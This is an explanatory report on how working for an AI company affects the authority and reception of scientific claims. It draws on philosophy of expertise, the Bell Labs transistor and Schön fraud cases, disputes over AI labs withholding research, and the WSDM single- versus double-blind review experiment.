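# How working for an AI company affects the authority and reception of scientific claims

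## Why the source of a scientific claim matters

Companies that build leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, usually called AI labs, also publish research about them. These labs include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Much of the research is engineering, and users soon find out whether it works. But the labs also publish on questions that neither science nor philosophy has settled, such as whether a language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) can reason or could be conscious. Reviewers, journalists and officials who read these papers often know who employs the authors, and this can affect how they judge the claims.

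A reader who wants to know whether language models can introspect, that is, detect and report their own internal states, might find two papers with different conclusions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic, concludes that the company's Claude models have some ability to introspect, though a highly unreliable one. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), from New York University, judges the evidence so far insufficient. The reader can check neither paper. Lindsey altered the activity inside Claude while it ran and tested whether the model noticed, which requires access that outsiders lack. Singh and colleagues therefore could not repeat the experiment directly, so they ran a version of it on models whose inner workings are open to anyone. They link to their code, but using it takes training and hardware. The reader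 can easily see where the authors work, because each paper lists their employer under the title.

### Relying on people who know more

In this report, authority means the readiness of others to accept a claim because of who makes it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that this kind of deference is often rational. A long tradition in philosophy, with Kant's advice to think for oneself near its center, makes it look like a lapse. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none. B has not done the research, may lack the training to do it, and may be unable to follow A's reasons even when A explains them. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, and for Hardwig this is enough to make B's belief rational. Someone who refused all such help would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

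But Hardwig points out that B's reasons for trusting A are not evidence for the claim itself. Hearing about A does not change the strength of the case for the claim, and someone at the end of the chain must hold the actual evidence. For the Claude experiments, that evidence is held inside Anthropic.

Unlike B, the reader with two papers also faces experts who disagree. Hardwig discussed this problem only in a footnote. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, addressed it by listing five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and the expert's past record.

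Some of these help less than one would hope. Most steps in a technical argument lie beyond the novice, who can at best notice which side keeps answering the other's objections. Counting heads works only if the heads are partly independent. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' believing it. Y's agreement adds weight to X's only if

P(Y | X and H) > P(Y | X and not-H),

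which is to say, only if Y is more likely to go along with X when the claim is true than when it is false. If Y would follow X 80% of the time either way, Y's agreement is worth nothing extra. By this standard ten news stories that merely repeat a company's announcement are one source.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a novice's best guide to whether to trust them. Few people today can work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and check, and whoever predicted it correctly earns some trust. Contested questions, on which informed researchers disagree and no accepted test yet decides, have no such check, at least for now. Introspection in language models is one of these questions, since researchers still argue about what would count as an instance. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large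 Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) did not count a model's account of how it wrote a "creative" text as introspection, but they accepted as a minimal case a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Without settled answers to check experts' records against, readers rely more on credentials and interests, and a company's name is relevant to both.

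University researchers can be on both sides of such a dispute, though. Lederman and Mahowald, both at the University of Texas, reproduced Lindsey's test in open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). They accept a limited form of introspection, in which a model detects an anomaly without reliably identifying it. A year earlier, Mahowald had also co-written *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025), which used a different test and found no sign of introspection.

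### Two opposite inferences

An AI lab knows more about its own models' flaws than outsiders do, but it would prefer that people believe the models don't have them. A reader who sees the lab's name on a claim about its models could therefore trust the claim more because the lab is well informed, or less because it has a stake in the answer.

The lab's advantage is that it has the models, the data and the computing power. Song and colleagues tested only open models because they needed the probabilities that a model assigns to possible words, which most commercial systems don't provide. Lindsey could use nine production versions of Claude, plus unreleased variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests. Social media firms have a similar advantage. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) notes that only they can run experiments across a whole platform.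 Goldman compares rival experts to rival eyewitnesses, where a juror can reasonably ask who was at the scene. In this comparison, the lab's researchers are the witnesses who were there.

One reason to trust the lab less is that it gains from some answers. Goldman argues that if a novice has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, none in a second, and nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the second expert more. An expert witness whom defense lawyers hire repeatedly has a reason to keep giving strong testimony, and may do so sincerely. Goldman adds that a whole research community can overstate its evidence to outsiders to protect its funding. This applies to universities too, and an academic may also gain attention by contradicting a famous company.

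A suspicious reader also has to say which finding would benefit the company, and this can be hard. A finding that Claude has some insight into itself might make the product look more advanced, but it might also alarm customers and regulators. Lindsey names greater transparency as a possible benefit of introspective models and more advanced deception as a possible danger. The benefit to the company is much clearer when its model passes a safety test.

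Trust has more than one part, so readers can trust a scientist in one respect and doubt them in another. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (2015), Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme had people read a blog post by a fictitious scientist and rate its author on pairs of opposite adjectives, such as competent and incompetent or honest and dishonest. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers labeled expertise, integrity and benevolence. Expertise and benevolence were only loosely correlated (0.37, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A company's name could therefore raise a reader's estimate of an author's expertise while lowering their estimate of the author's good will. A survey with only the question "do you trust this?" might then show no effect, because the two changes could offset each other.

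Interests can also influence which studies a lab runs, finishes and releases. This selection can make the published studies unrepresentative of all those done. A lab could publish only true results and still leave a false impression if it withheld unfavorable ones. Universities select too, but a company can have a commercial reason to do so, and it often has the only copy of the model.

### What the author line leaves out

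An affiliation is the employer or institution named beside an author on a paper. An industry tie is broader and covers employment by a company, funding from it or collaboration with it, whether or not the paper states it. Affiliations often don't show these ties. For example, the acknowledgements of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) place the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, the sort of tie that a count of affiliations can miss. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* found that the share of papers with a visible company link more than doubled when it counted competing-interest statements, funding notes and acknowledgements as well as company employees. That share leaves out any ties that nobody disclosed.

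Author affiliations often don't separate industry research from academic research. Shanahan, for example, lists both Google DeepMind and Imperial College London. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a survey of research on language technology, found that about 28% of papers had at least one company-affiliated author, but under 3% had only company authors. Roughly nine in ten "industry" papers in that field were therefore joint work, so any count of industry research depends on how those papers are classified. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) classified a paper as industry if it had even one company author, on the ground that the team probably had access to the company's resources. It still described its count as a lower bound, because a professor who lists only a university may also have company money.

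### Where labs publish, and who checks

The same finding can reach the public in several forms, and the amount of outside checking differs a great deal between them.

Journals and conferences ask other researchers whether a submitted paper deserves publication. In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper. In double-blind review, they aren't told, though they may know anyway if the company has already announced the result. Reviewers judge the manuscript and seldom rerun the experiments, which they couldn't do if the model is private.

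A preprint is a paper made public before peer review, or without it. Most AI preprints appear on arXiv, a server whose volunteer moderators screen submissions for topic and basic scholarly standards. The screening has become stricter. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the computer science section now takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a one-year suspension. These rules keep out junk, but moderators do not test whether a paper's findings are right.

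Labs also publish reports on their own websites, where the company alone decides who sees a draft. Anthropic put *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* on the Transformer Circuits Thread, its site for research on the inner workings of models. Axios published *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* on November 3, 2025, about two months before the paper appeared as a preprint. News readers therefore saw the claim about six months before Singh and colleagues published their objections in May 2026.

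The fourth form is the system card, a report that a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. These reports have grown much longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts 6 pages of assessment in Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, and more than 200 in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. The later card includes an analysis by a psychologist. Each company largely chooses what to include. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that the document for Meta's Llama 4 emphasizes environmental footprint and community governance, while the one for xAI's Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals and resistance to attack.

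Outsiders take part in some of this testing. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 reports that several external organizations red-teamed the model, meaning they deliberately tried to make it misbehave. How much this should reassure readers depends on who the testers were and how much access they had, but most of the AI evaluation reports examined in *Audit Cards* (2025) omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

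### Separating the name from what comes with it

Suppose a journal sends out the same manuscript twice, first under Anthropic's name and then under a university's. The affiliation effect is the change that the institution's name causes in a claim's reception when the content stays the same. Reception is what happens to a claim after release, including review, citation, news coverage, use in policy and criticism. Researchers who study peer review have older terms for a similar effect. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* uses "prestige bias", or "halo effect", for cases where reviewers credit a paper with more accuracy because they recognize a famous author or institution.

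However, an affiliation effect is not necessarily a mistake. *The Peer Review Process* notes that a reviewer who knows the authors can compare the manuscript with their earlier work. If a lab's papers are more or less reliable than others, a reader who adjusts their trust to match is using relevant information.

Because real papers do not come in such duplicates, one usually has to compare a group of company papers with a group of university papers. If the company papers are cited more, that alone is very weak evidence about the effect of the company's name. The company may have spent more on experiments, hired stronger researchers, chosen topics that are currently popular, or had a press office to publicize the work. Where the papers appear also differs. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* shows that company papers cluster at certain conferences, above all at EMNLP,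 a large meeting on language technology, where they make up more than a third of the papers. The best-known labs are also famous as well as commercial, so comparing Google DeepMind with an obscure college mixes the effect of fame with the effect of being a company.

Journalists may cover a paper because they recognize the company, which is an affiliation effect, or because a publicist phoned them, which is an effect of the company's resources. Publicity is hard to classify because both kinds of coverage look alike in the data.

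The cleanest way to test whether a claim's source affects its reception is a randomized experiment. In some experiments, researchers show readers abstracts and vary the stated source. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* describes one that compared rich and poor countries as sources. Readers scored each abstract from 0 to 100 for strength of evidence, relevance and whether they would recommend it to a peer. The researchers called it a speed-reading survey to hide its purpose. The same could be done with companies. Other experiments use real reviewers. *The present and future of peer review* explains that the computing conference WSDM combined single-blind and double-blind review for its 2017 meeting, which let researchers compare recommendations from reviewers who could see names and affiliations with those from reviewers who could not. Such experiments isolate the effect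 of what readers can see, but the author line shows reviewers the person and the employer together, so revealing it does not separate their effects. A score on an abstract is also weak evidence of how a field will eventually judge the claim.

A second approach looks for discoveries that two teams made at about the same time. Bikard (2018), in *Made in Academia*, argued that simply comparing company and university papers would be uninformative because their scientists typically work on different projects. He therefore collected 39 sets of "paper twins", each reporting the same or a very similar discovery from at least one company team and one academic team, and checked which of them later patents cited. This keeps the discovery almost constant while the institution changes. However, there are few twins on contested questions. The two introspection papers don't qualify because they disagree,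 and there is no second team when only one company can run the experiment.

Where neither is possible, researchers use statistical adjustment. They record what they can about each paper and estimate how much difference affiliation makes among papers alike in those respects. One model in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) includes year and conference along with affiliation, and excludes papers with both company and university authors. The exclusion sharpens the contrast, but in a field where most company papers are joint work, it also discards most company papers. A regression also can't adjust for what nobody recorded, and few datasets include the quality of the experiment or how hard the press office promoted the paper.

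## How company laboratories decide what to publish, from Bell Labs to today's AI labs

Comparisons of company and university papers cover only released papers. A university physicist can usually send a finished paper to a journal the same day. A company physicist may first need approval from a manager and a patent attorney, who will consider how the paper could help or harm the company. Their decisions determine which of the company's claims the public can judge.

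### Why a company publishes at all

Many companies publish their research, even though this gives competitors free access to results the company paid for. According to *Firms with the highest R&D spending* (2018), a note from the Washington think tank ITIF, 84% of the 2,500 firms with the largest research budgets published something between 2011 and 2015. Together they produced over 300,000 publications, roughly as many as French academia did.

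*Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 studies and sorts the motives into five groups: gaining access to outside knowledge, attracting and keeping researchers, supporting a patent strategy, building a reputation, and helping to sell products. Scientists like to publish, partly because papers help them get their next job, so a company that lets them publish can recruit better people. Publishing also helps a company's staff learn from academics, who talk more openly with people who contribute to the field. Drug companies use published trials to persuade regulators and doctors.

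Patents can give a company reason to publish or to wait. An invention must be new to earn a patent, so a company that publishes too early can spoil its own application. It can also publish to block a rival's patent, a tactic called defensive publishing. AI companies make the same calculations. Chapados, of the business software company ServiceNow, told The Logic that the firm is less likely to publish on technology it is building into products, and that it sometimes files for legal protection before a paper goes out. Socher, of the search company You.com, thought publishing makes sense for a startup only once it earns money.

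Of a company's motives for publishing, reputation bears most directly on authority. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi describe publication as a form of certification that assures investors, customers and government agencies that the company's research is good. On this view, the company lends its authority to the paper and also hopes to gain authority from it. A company that publishes for reputation has a reason to publish solid work, since an embarrassing error would damage the reputation it is trying to build, but it has much less reason to publish solid work that makes its products look bad.

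The evidence for this list of motives is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Only 95 of the 164 studies that Rotolo and colleagues reviewed discussed a motive. Most of the studies of individual firms covered a single industry, often drugs, biotechnology or chemicals, where patents work differently than in software.

In the United States, the balance of these motives seems to have shifted against publishing. Arora and colleagues followed 4,608 listed American companies from 1980 to 2006 and found 452,297 scientific articles with at least one company author. Firms that were already publishing in the early 1980s averaged about 19 papers a year then and about 14 a decade later. The number of papers in the most-cited quarter of journals fell by about a third, while the number in the least-cited quarter showed no clear change. IBM published 1,212 papers in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its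 annual patents rose from 853 to 3,626. Since 1989, IBM had required its scientists to earn between a quarter and half of their performance points through patents.

Did companies do less science, or did they do as much and keep more of it private? Arora and colleagues tried to tell these apart with stock prices. They gave each firm a stock of published science, calculated as

stock this year = this year's papers + 0.85 × last year's stock,

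with each paper weighted by its citations. Suppose that research had simply become more expensive, or that publishing had become riskier. The science a firm had already published would then be harder to replace, and investors should probably have valued it more. In fact they valued it less, while the value they put on patents held steady. Arora and colleagues conclude that companies were getting less benefit from doing science themselves. One explanation they offer, without testing it, is that buying inventions from universities and startups had become easier. They concede that they cannot rule out a change in publishing habits.

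It is also unclear whether the decline continued. The firms in ITIF's note, which come from many countries and a later period, increased their output. Rotolo and colleagues treat the question as open.

### Bell Labs and the transistor

Bell Labs, founded in 1925 as the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, is the usual example of a company laboratory that behaved like a university. It could do this because AT&T had a regulated monopoly over most of the country's telephone service, and part of what customers paid for their calls went to research. No rival telephone company was in a position to use Bell's papers to win those customers, so the main drawback of publishing, that it helps competitors, was unusually small. AT&T also needed the goodwill of a government that could break it up, and famous science helped it earn that goodwill.

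Bell Labs scientists needed approval from their managers and the patent department before publishing a paper. They could then submit it to an outside journal such as *Physical Review*, whose editors did not answer to AT&T, or to the company's own *Bell System Technical Journal*. Papers in the company's journal were not necessarily weak. Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory appeared there in 1948, and mathematicians anywhere could check it because it contained the whole argument.

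The transistor, a small device that amplifies or switches an electrical signal, was harder to publish. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain demonstrated it to laboratory officials on December 23, 1947. Patent attorneys started work within days, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Surface State Job*. *True Genius*, a biography of Bardeen (Hoddeson 2002), reports that the executive Mervin Kelly copied the Manhattan Project's secrecy rules. Kelly declared the invention "Bell Labs confidential" and gave it the dull code name "Surface States Project".

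The patent review delayed publication of the transistor by about six months. Bray (1997), a physicist who had worked on the same material, germanium, at Purdue University, recounts that the inventors, Bardeen and Brattain, feared Purdue would find the transistor and publish first. Their fear was reasonable, since the Purdue group had already observed several of the relevant effects without understanding them. If the group had understood these effects in the spring of 1948, Bell Labs would have lost the scientific credit because of the delay.

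The armed forces also had a say. About a week before the announcement, Bell Labs showed the device to military officials. PBS's *Telling the Military* quotes Brattain as recalling that the officials "had to take action if they wanted to stop it". They didn't, and the laboratory held a press conference in New York on June 30, 1948. The Computer History Museum's *1947* dates the scientific paper in *Physical Review* to July 15, so physicists could not read the evidence until two weeks after the press heard the claim.

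The Bell Labs name did not impress reporters much. According to Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor*, the *New York Times* gave the transistor a few paragraphs on page 46, in a column of radio news. Scientists were more enthusiastic once they had the paper. They also had less need to trust the company, because a well-equipped laboratory could press two fine contacts onto a piece of germanium and check whether it amplified a signal.

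Company managers also influenced who got the credit. They ordered that nobody photograph Bardeen and Brattain without their colleague William Shockley, who had not built the device, and Shockley is at the front of the publicity pictures.

### The Schön fraud

By 2000, Bell Labs no longer belonged to a monopoly. AT&T had been broken up in 1984, and most of the laboratory had passed in 1996 to Lucent, an equipment maker with many competitors. Jan Hendrik Schön, a young German physicist at the laboratory, then began to report astonishing results. Schön reported that organic crystals, which normally conduct electricity badly, could act as superconductors and lasers, and that a layer of single molecules could work as a transistor. *Science* and *Nature* published many of these papers.

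Bell Labs managers heard of problems in the autumn of 2001 and attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping, as Cherry Ann Murray, the labs' director of physical science research, explained in Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*. The following spring, physicists elsewhere noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments matched even in their noise, the random jitter in a measurement. Two experiments might well give similar curves, but their noise should differ.

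In late May 2002, the management of Bell Labs asked five scientists to investigate possible scientific misconduct. They reported in September in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002). The chair, Malcolm Beasley, came from Stanford, and two other members also worked at universities. The remaining two came from Bell Labs and from a company that Lucent had spun off. Bell Labs had no misconduct policy of its own, so the committee used the federal policy that universities follow, which allows a finding of misconduct only if the evidence shows that misconduct is more likely than not.

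The committee examined 24 allegations about 25 papers and found misconduct in 16 of them. Schön had kept no proper laboratory records, had deleted almost all the original data, and could not produce a working device. With minor exceptions, he had made the devices, taken the measurements and processed the data alone. Semiconductor Digest's *Bell physicist found responsible for misconduct in nano research* (2002) called the case the first of scientific misconduct in the laboratory's 77 years.

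Several groups could have caught this earlier, including the papers' roughly twenty co-authors. Some were very experienced, but apparently none had watched the decisive measurements. The committee cleared them of misconduct but found, CBS News reported, that they had implicitly endorsed the work. It called for clear standards on co-authors' responsibilities to readers. Brinkman, a former head of research at Bell Labs, also asked physicists to consider how responsible each co-author is for the whole paper.

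The journals also failed to catch the fraud. EBSCO's *Inquiry Reveals That Physicist Jan Hendrik Schön Faked His Research* reports eight retractions in *Science*, seven in *Nature*, six in the *Physical Review* journals and four in *Applied Physics Letters*. Reviewers saw one manuscript at a time and had no access to the raw data, so they had little reason to compare graphs across papers.

Bell Labs also withdrew half a dozen patent applications for inventions that did not exist. Patent attorneys check whether an idea is new and worth owning, but they normally take the scientist's word that it works. An outsider who knew that Bell Labs vetted its papers could easily have taken the vetting as stronger evidence for the results than it was. After the scandal, a spokesman promised more internal discussion and peer review before publication, and clearer duties for supervisors.

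To some extent, readers probably accepted the Bell Labs name in place of replication. Many groups tried and failed to repeat Schön's experiments, but few published their failures. A failed attempt might only mean that the second laboratory was less skilled, which was easy to believe when the first was Bell Labs, with its excellent crystal growers. Readers therefore had a reason to question their own judgment before questioning the results, as they would not have had with an unknown group.

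But the company's name was only one source of trust. Schön also had a distinguished senior co-author, Bertram Batlogg, and the best-known journals had accepted his papers. Universities have had frauds of similar size, such as the fabricated stem cell results that Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University published in *Science* in 2004 and 2005. Schön's case shows that fame can delay doubt, but not whether doubt would have come sooner at a famous university. Comparing his published graphs eventually exposed the fraud, and anyone with access to a library could have done it.

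### Which AI companies publish, and on what

Most AI companies hardly publish. In *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) examined 317 "unicorns", private startups worth at least a billion dollars. More than half had never led a scientific paper, and a few firms accounted for much of the citation total. According to a reader's summary on Hacker News, OpenAI had the most cumulative citations, followed by Megvii, Hugging Face and Waymo, with Anthropic seventh.

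The study counts only papers led by startups, which excludes those led by Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI from five leading companies, dividing each paper among institutions by their share of its authors. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta together account for 1,402 of the resulting 1,527 company papers, or about 92%. The startup study's finding of negligible participation is therefore weak evidence about the industry's research as a whole. Its counting rule also leaves out papers on which startup staff helped a university team.

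Counts that rely on research catalogs can also miss labs that publish on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open catalog, so they collected them from the company's website.

A startup that publishes nothing isn't necessarily hiding anything. Ioannidis had studied health startups and found that only 34 of 425 papers from the current unicorns were highly cited, but he still told MedCity News (2019) that a company's scientific publications might lag behind its valuation for legitimate reasons. A young firm may be busy building its product, as Socher's was. The worry is that investors and customers will believe a company's claims about its technology when scientists have had no papers to examine.

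The labs that do publish choose their topics differently from universities. Strauss and colleagues compared research from the five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They used a language model to sort 9,439 papers on generative AI and identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. Company work concentrated on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and on testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

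Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that arise once people use the products. They found such words in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers and concluded that companies severely neglect these risks, but their counts support a milder conclusion. The table shows some of these counts as a share of each group's generative AI papers.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
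|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Companies wrote relatively little on misinformation and medicine. For their size, they wrote about twice as much as universities on accuracy, and neither group wrote much on persuasion or addiction. Most of the company counts are in single digits, so a few papers that used different words could change these results. The sample also excludes system cards, some of which discuss persuasion.

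The reasons for the difference are harder to establish than the difference itself. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the labs' preoccupation with existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy or permanently cripple humanity. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version in *IEEE Access*, gives this explanation in its abstract. The explanation may be right, but motives cannot be inferred from counts of topics, and part of the pattern could also have a more mundane cause. Alignment research often requires training large models, which companies can afford, whereas academics can measure bias in a finished model from outside the company.

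Companies hold records of how millions of people use their products, so they are far better placed than universities to study persuasion or addiction in practice. But the results of those studies could end up in a lawsuit. A lab that wanted to avoid trouble could choose not to run them, and would then have no bad results to suppress.

### Papers that companies delayed or blocked

The best-known dispute over a finished paper began at Google in late 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. The paper reviewed the risks of ever larger language models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru replied with conditions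 for staying at the company. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru maintains that she was fired.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, replied that the team had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, though the review needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. These are ordinary criticisms, and reviewers usually deal with such omissions by asking for more references. Removing the Google employees' names would not have added any references, but it would have stopped readers from treating the paper as Google's own view of a technology it was selling. That reason has more to do with the company's authority than with the science.

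The same month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and that managers had urged some authors to strike a positive tone. *Stochastic Parrots* came out at an academic conference in March 2021 and became one of the most cited papers on its subject. Google could not stop it, because Bender did not work there and the paper drew on published research. If it had depended on Google's internal data, Gebru's co-authors could hardly have published it alone.

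Several years later, in a more competitive market, Google DeepMind introduced stricter vetting of papers, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 from interviews with seven current and former scientists. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Bardeen and Brattain waited about as long, but for a different purpose. Bell Labs wanted everyone to know about their work once it had the patents, whereas an embargo on strategic papers works by keeping rivals uninformed.

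In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and OpenAI, a competitor, built ChatGPT on it. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher later told a newspaper. Economists who study corporate science would see withholding such research as a rational response to competition, and it need not make the papers Google still publishes less accurate.

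Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats scientists' claims that DeepMind held back work in which Google's models did poorly, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that some papers never got permission to be published. If the claims are true, the published comparisons are a biased sample, though the bias is not simply in Google's favor, since publicizing a flaw in a competitor's product would have helped Google. One scientist said the lab withheld the work on OpenAI because it did not want to seem to be retaliating.

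Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the lab denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. These outlets were all retelling one newspaper report, so the claims depend on the accounts of the seven scientists, whom the newspaper did not name.

Safety reports can also arrive late. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a model card, a document that summarizes a model's abilities, limits and tests. A spokesperson said on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that there was still no card a week later. Google published one later that month. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign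 group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). OpenAI had also released the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the product. Both companies may have tested their systems well, but people were using them before outsiders could read about the tests.

OpenAI has had its own disagreements about what staff may publish. When Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, left in October 2024, Fortune (2024) recalled an earlier quarrel in which chief executive Sam Altman had criticized a board member over a research paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. Brundage wrote that some limits on publishing are reasonable in a company, but that OpenAI's, which Brundage had helped to draft, had become too tight. This complaint is more informative than a blanket accusation of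 censorship because Brundage accepted the principle and objected to how far the company took it.

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's research team, left the company in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Four people told *Wired* that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs. At least one other member of the team had also left. Cunningham joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

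OpenAI rejected this account, saying it had only widened the scope of its economic research. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) quotes this response from *Wired*. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on "hard subjects". He reasoned that OpenAI puts the technology into the world and so has to take responsibility for what follows.

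Kwon's point still leaves cause for worry, even if one accepts it. A company that must fix a problem has good reason to study it, but if it must also defend its product, it has reason to withhold its findings until it can announce a solution. The public evidence consists of one signed message, several anonymous accounts and a denial, and does not settle how often this happened. Nobody has produced a list of the studies that OpenAI supposedly held back. *Stochastic Parrots* did not need private company data, but outside economists could not produce any such studies themselves without OpenAI's private records of how people use ChatGPT.

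OpenAI describes a program in which university economists join its research team part-time to lead their own work, and it offers support for independent inquiry. This helps outside researchers get access to company data, and a tenured professor has less to fear from an unwelcome result than an employee does. How well the program protects unfavorable findings depends on who has the final say over publication, and on whether the economists can take the data elsewhere if OpenAI objects.

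A company can also change what it publishes by reassigning its scientists. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Google had moved most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors to other work within the previous year. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had won Google DeepMind's leaders a share of a Nobel Prize. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relays the newspaper's view that Google was overhauling the research strategy that had made the lab famous. Such reassignments are not improper, and the scientists may do equally good work in their new posts. But outsiders will find the effect on the scientific literature harder to trace than that of blocking a paper, because there is no manuscript that could leak or author who could complain about its suppression.

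## What experiments show about readers who see a company's name

A few studies have come close to separating the effect of a company's name from the effects of its budget, topics and press office. Most showed some readers the name of whoever wrote or paid for a piece of research and hid it from others. The company's name helped in some studies, hurt in one, and made no measurable difference in others.

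### Reviewers at a computing conference

The experiment closest to an AI lab's situation took place at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split 242 reviewers into two equal groups and let only one group see authors' names and affiliations. Almost all of the 500 submissions went to two reviewers from each group. The submitted files did not include names, so both groups read the same text.

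Ninety of the papers had at least one author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook, which the researchers classed as top companies. They used the blind reviewers' ratings to estimate each paper's quality. Among reviewers who saw the names, the odds of recommending a paper from a top company were 2.10 times the odds for other papers of the same estimated quality.

This does not mean that a company paper was 2.10 times as likely to get a recommendation. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so

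odds = p / (1 − p), and p = odds / (1 + odds).

In the researchers' model, a paper of average quality with none of the listed author features had odds of 0.16, or a probability of about 14% (0.16/1.16). Having an author from a top company multiplies the odds by 2.10, to 0.336, which raises the probability to about 25% (0.336/1.336). The same multiplier would raise a 50% chance to 68%. The table gives the same conversion for other features, with the range of multipliers that fits the data reasonably well.

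| Feature of the paper | Odds multiplier | Plausible range | Chance of a recommendation, starting from 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author from a top company | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 | 25% |
| Famous author | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 | 21% |
| Author from a top university | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 | 20% |
| Mostly academic authors | 1.07 | 0.68 to 1.67 | 15% |

The ranges for companies and universities overlap a great deal, so the experiment does not establish that a top company's name helps more than a top university's. The last row, which matters more for this topic, shows that having mostly academic authors made no clear difference once the model accounted for the four famous companies. Reviewers seem to have favored well-known companies rather than companies in general, so an obscure startup might have gained nothing.

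Tomkins and colleagues describe an older experiment in which the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were, but in economics that group includes people at central banks and government agencies as well as companies.

At WSDM the names also influenced who reviewed what. Reviewers at such conferences first bid for the papers they want to read. Those who could see the authors bid for about a fifth fewer papers and favored papers from top companies and universities. Someone who bid for a paper because it came from Google may already have liked that team's work, whereas a blind reviewer of the same paper had probably picked it for its topic. Reviewers were therefore not matched to papers at random, even though they had been randomly assigned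 to the two groups.

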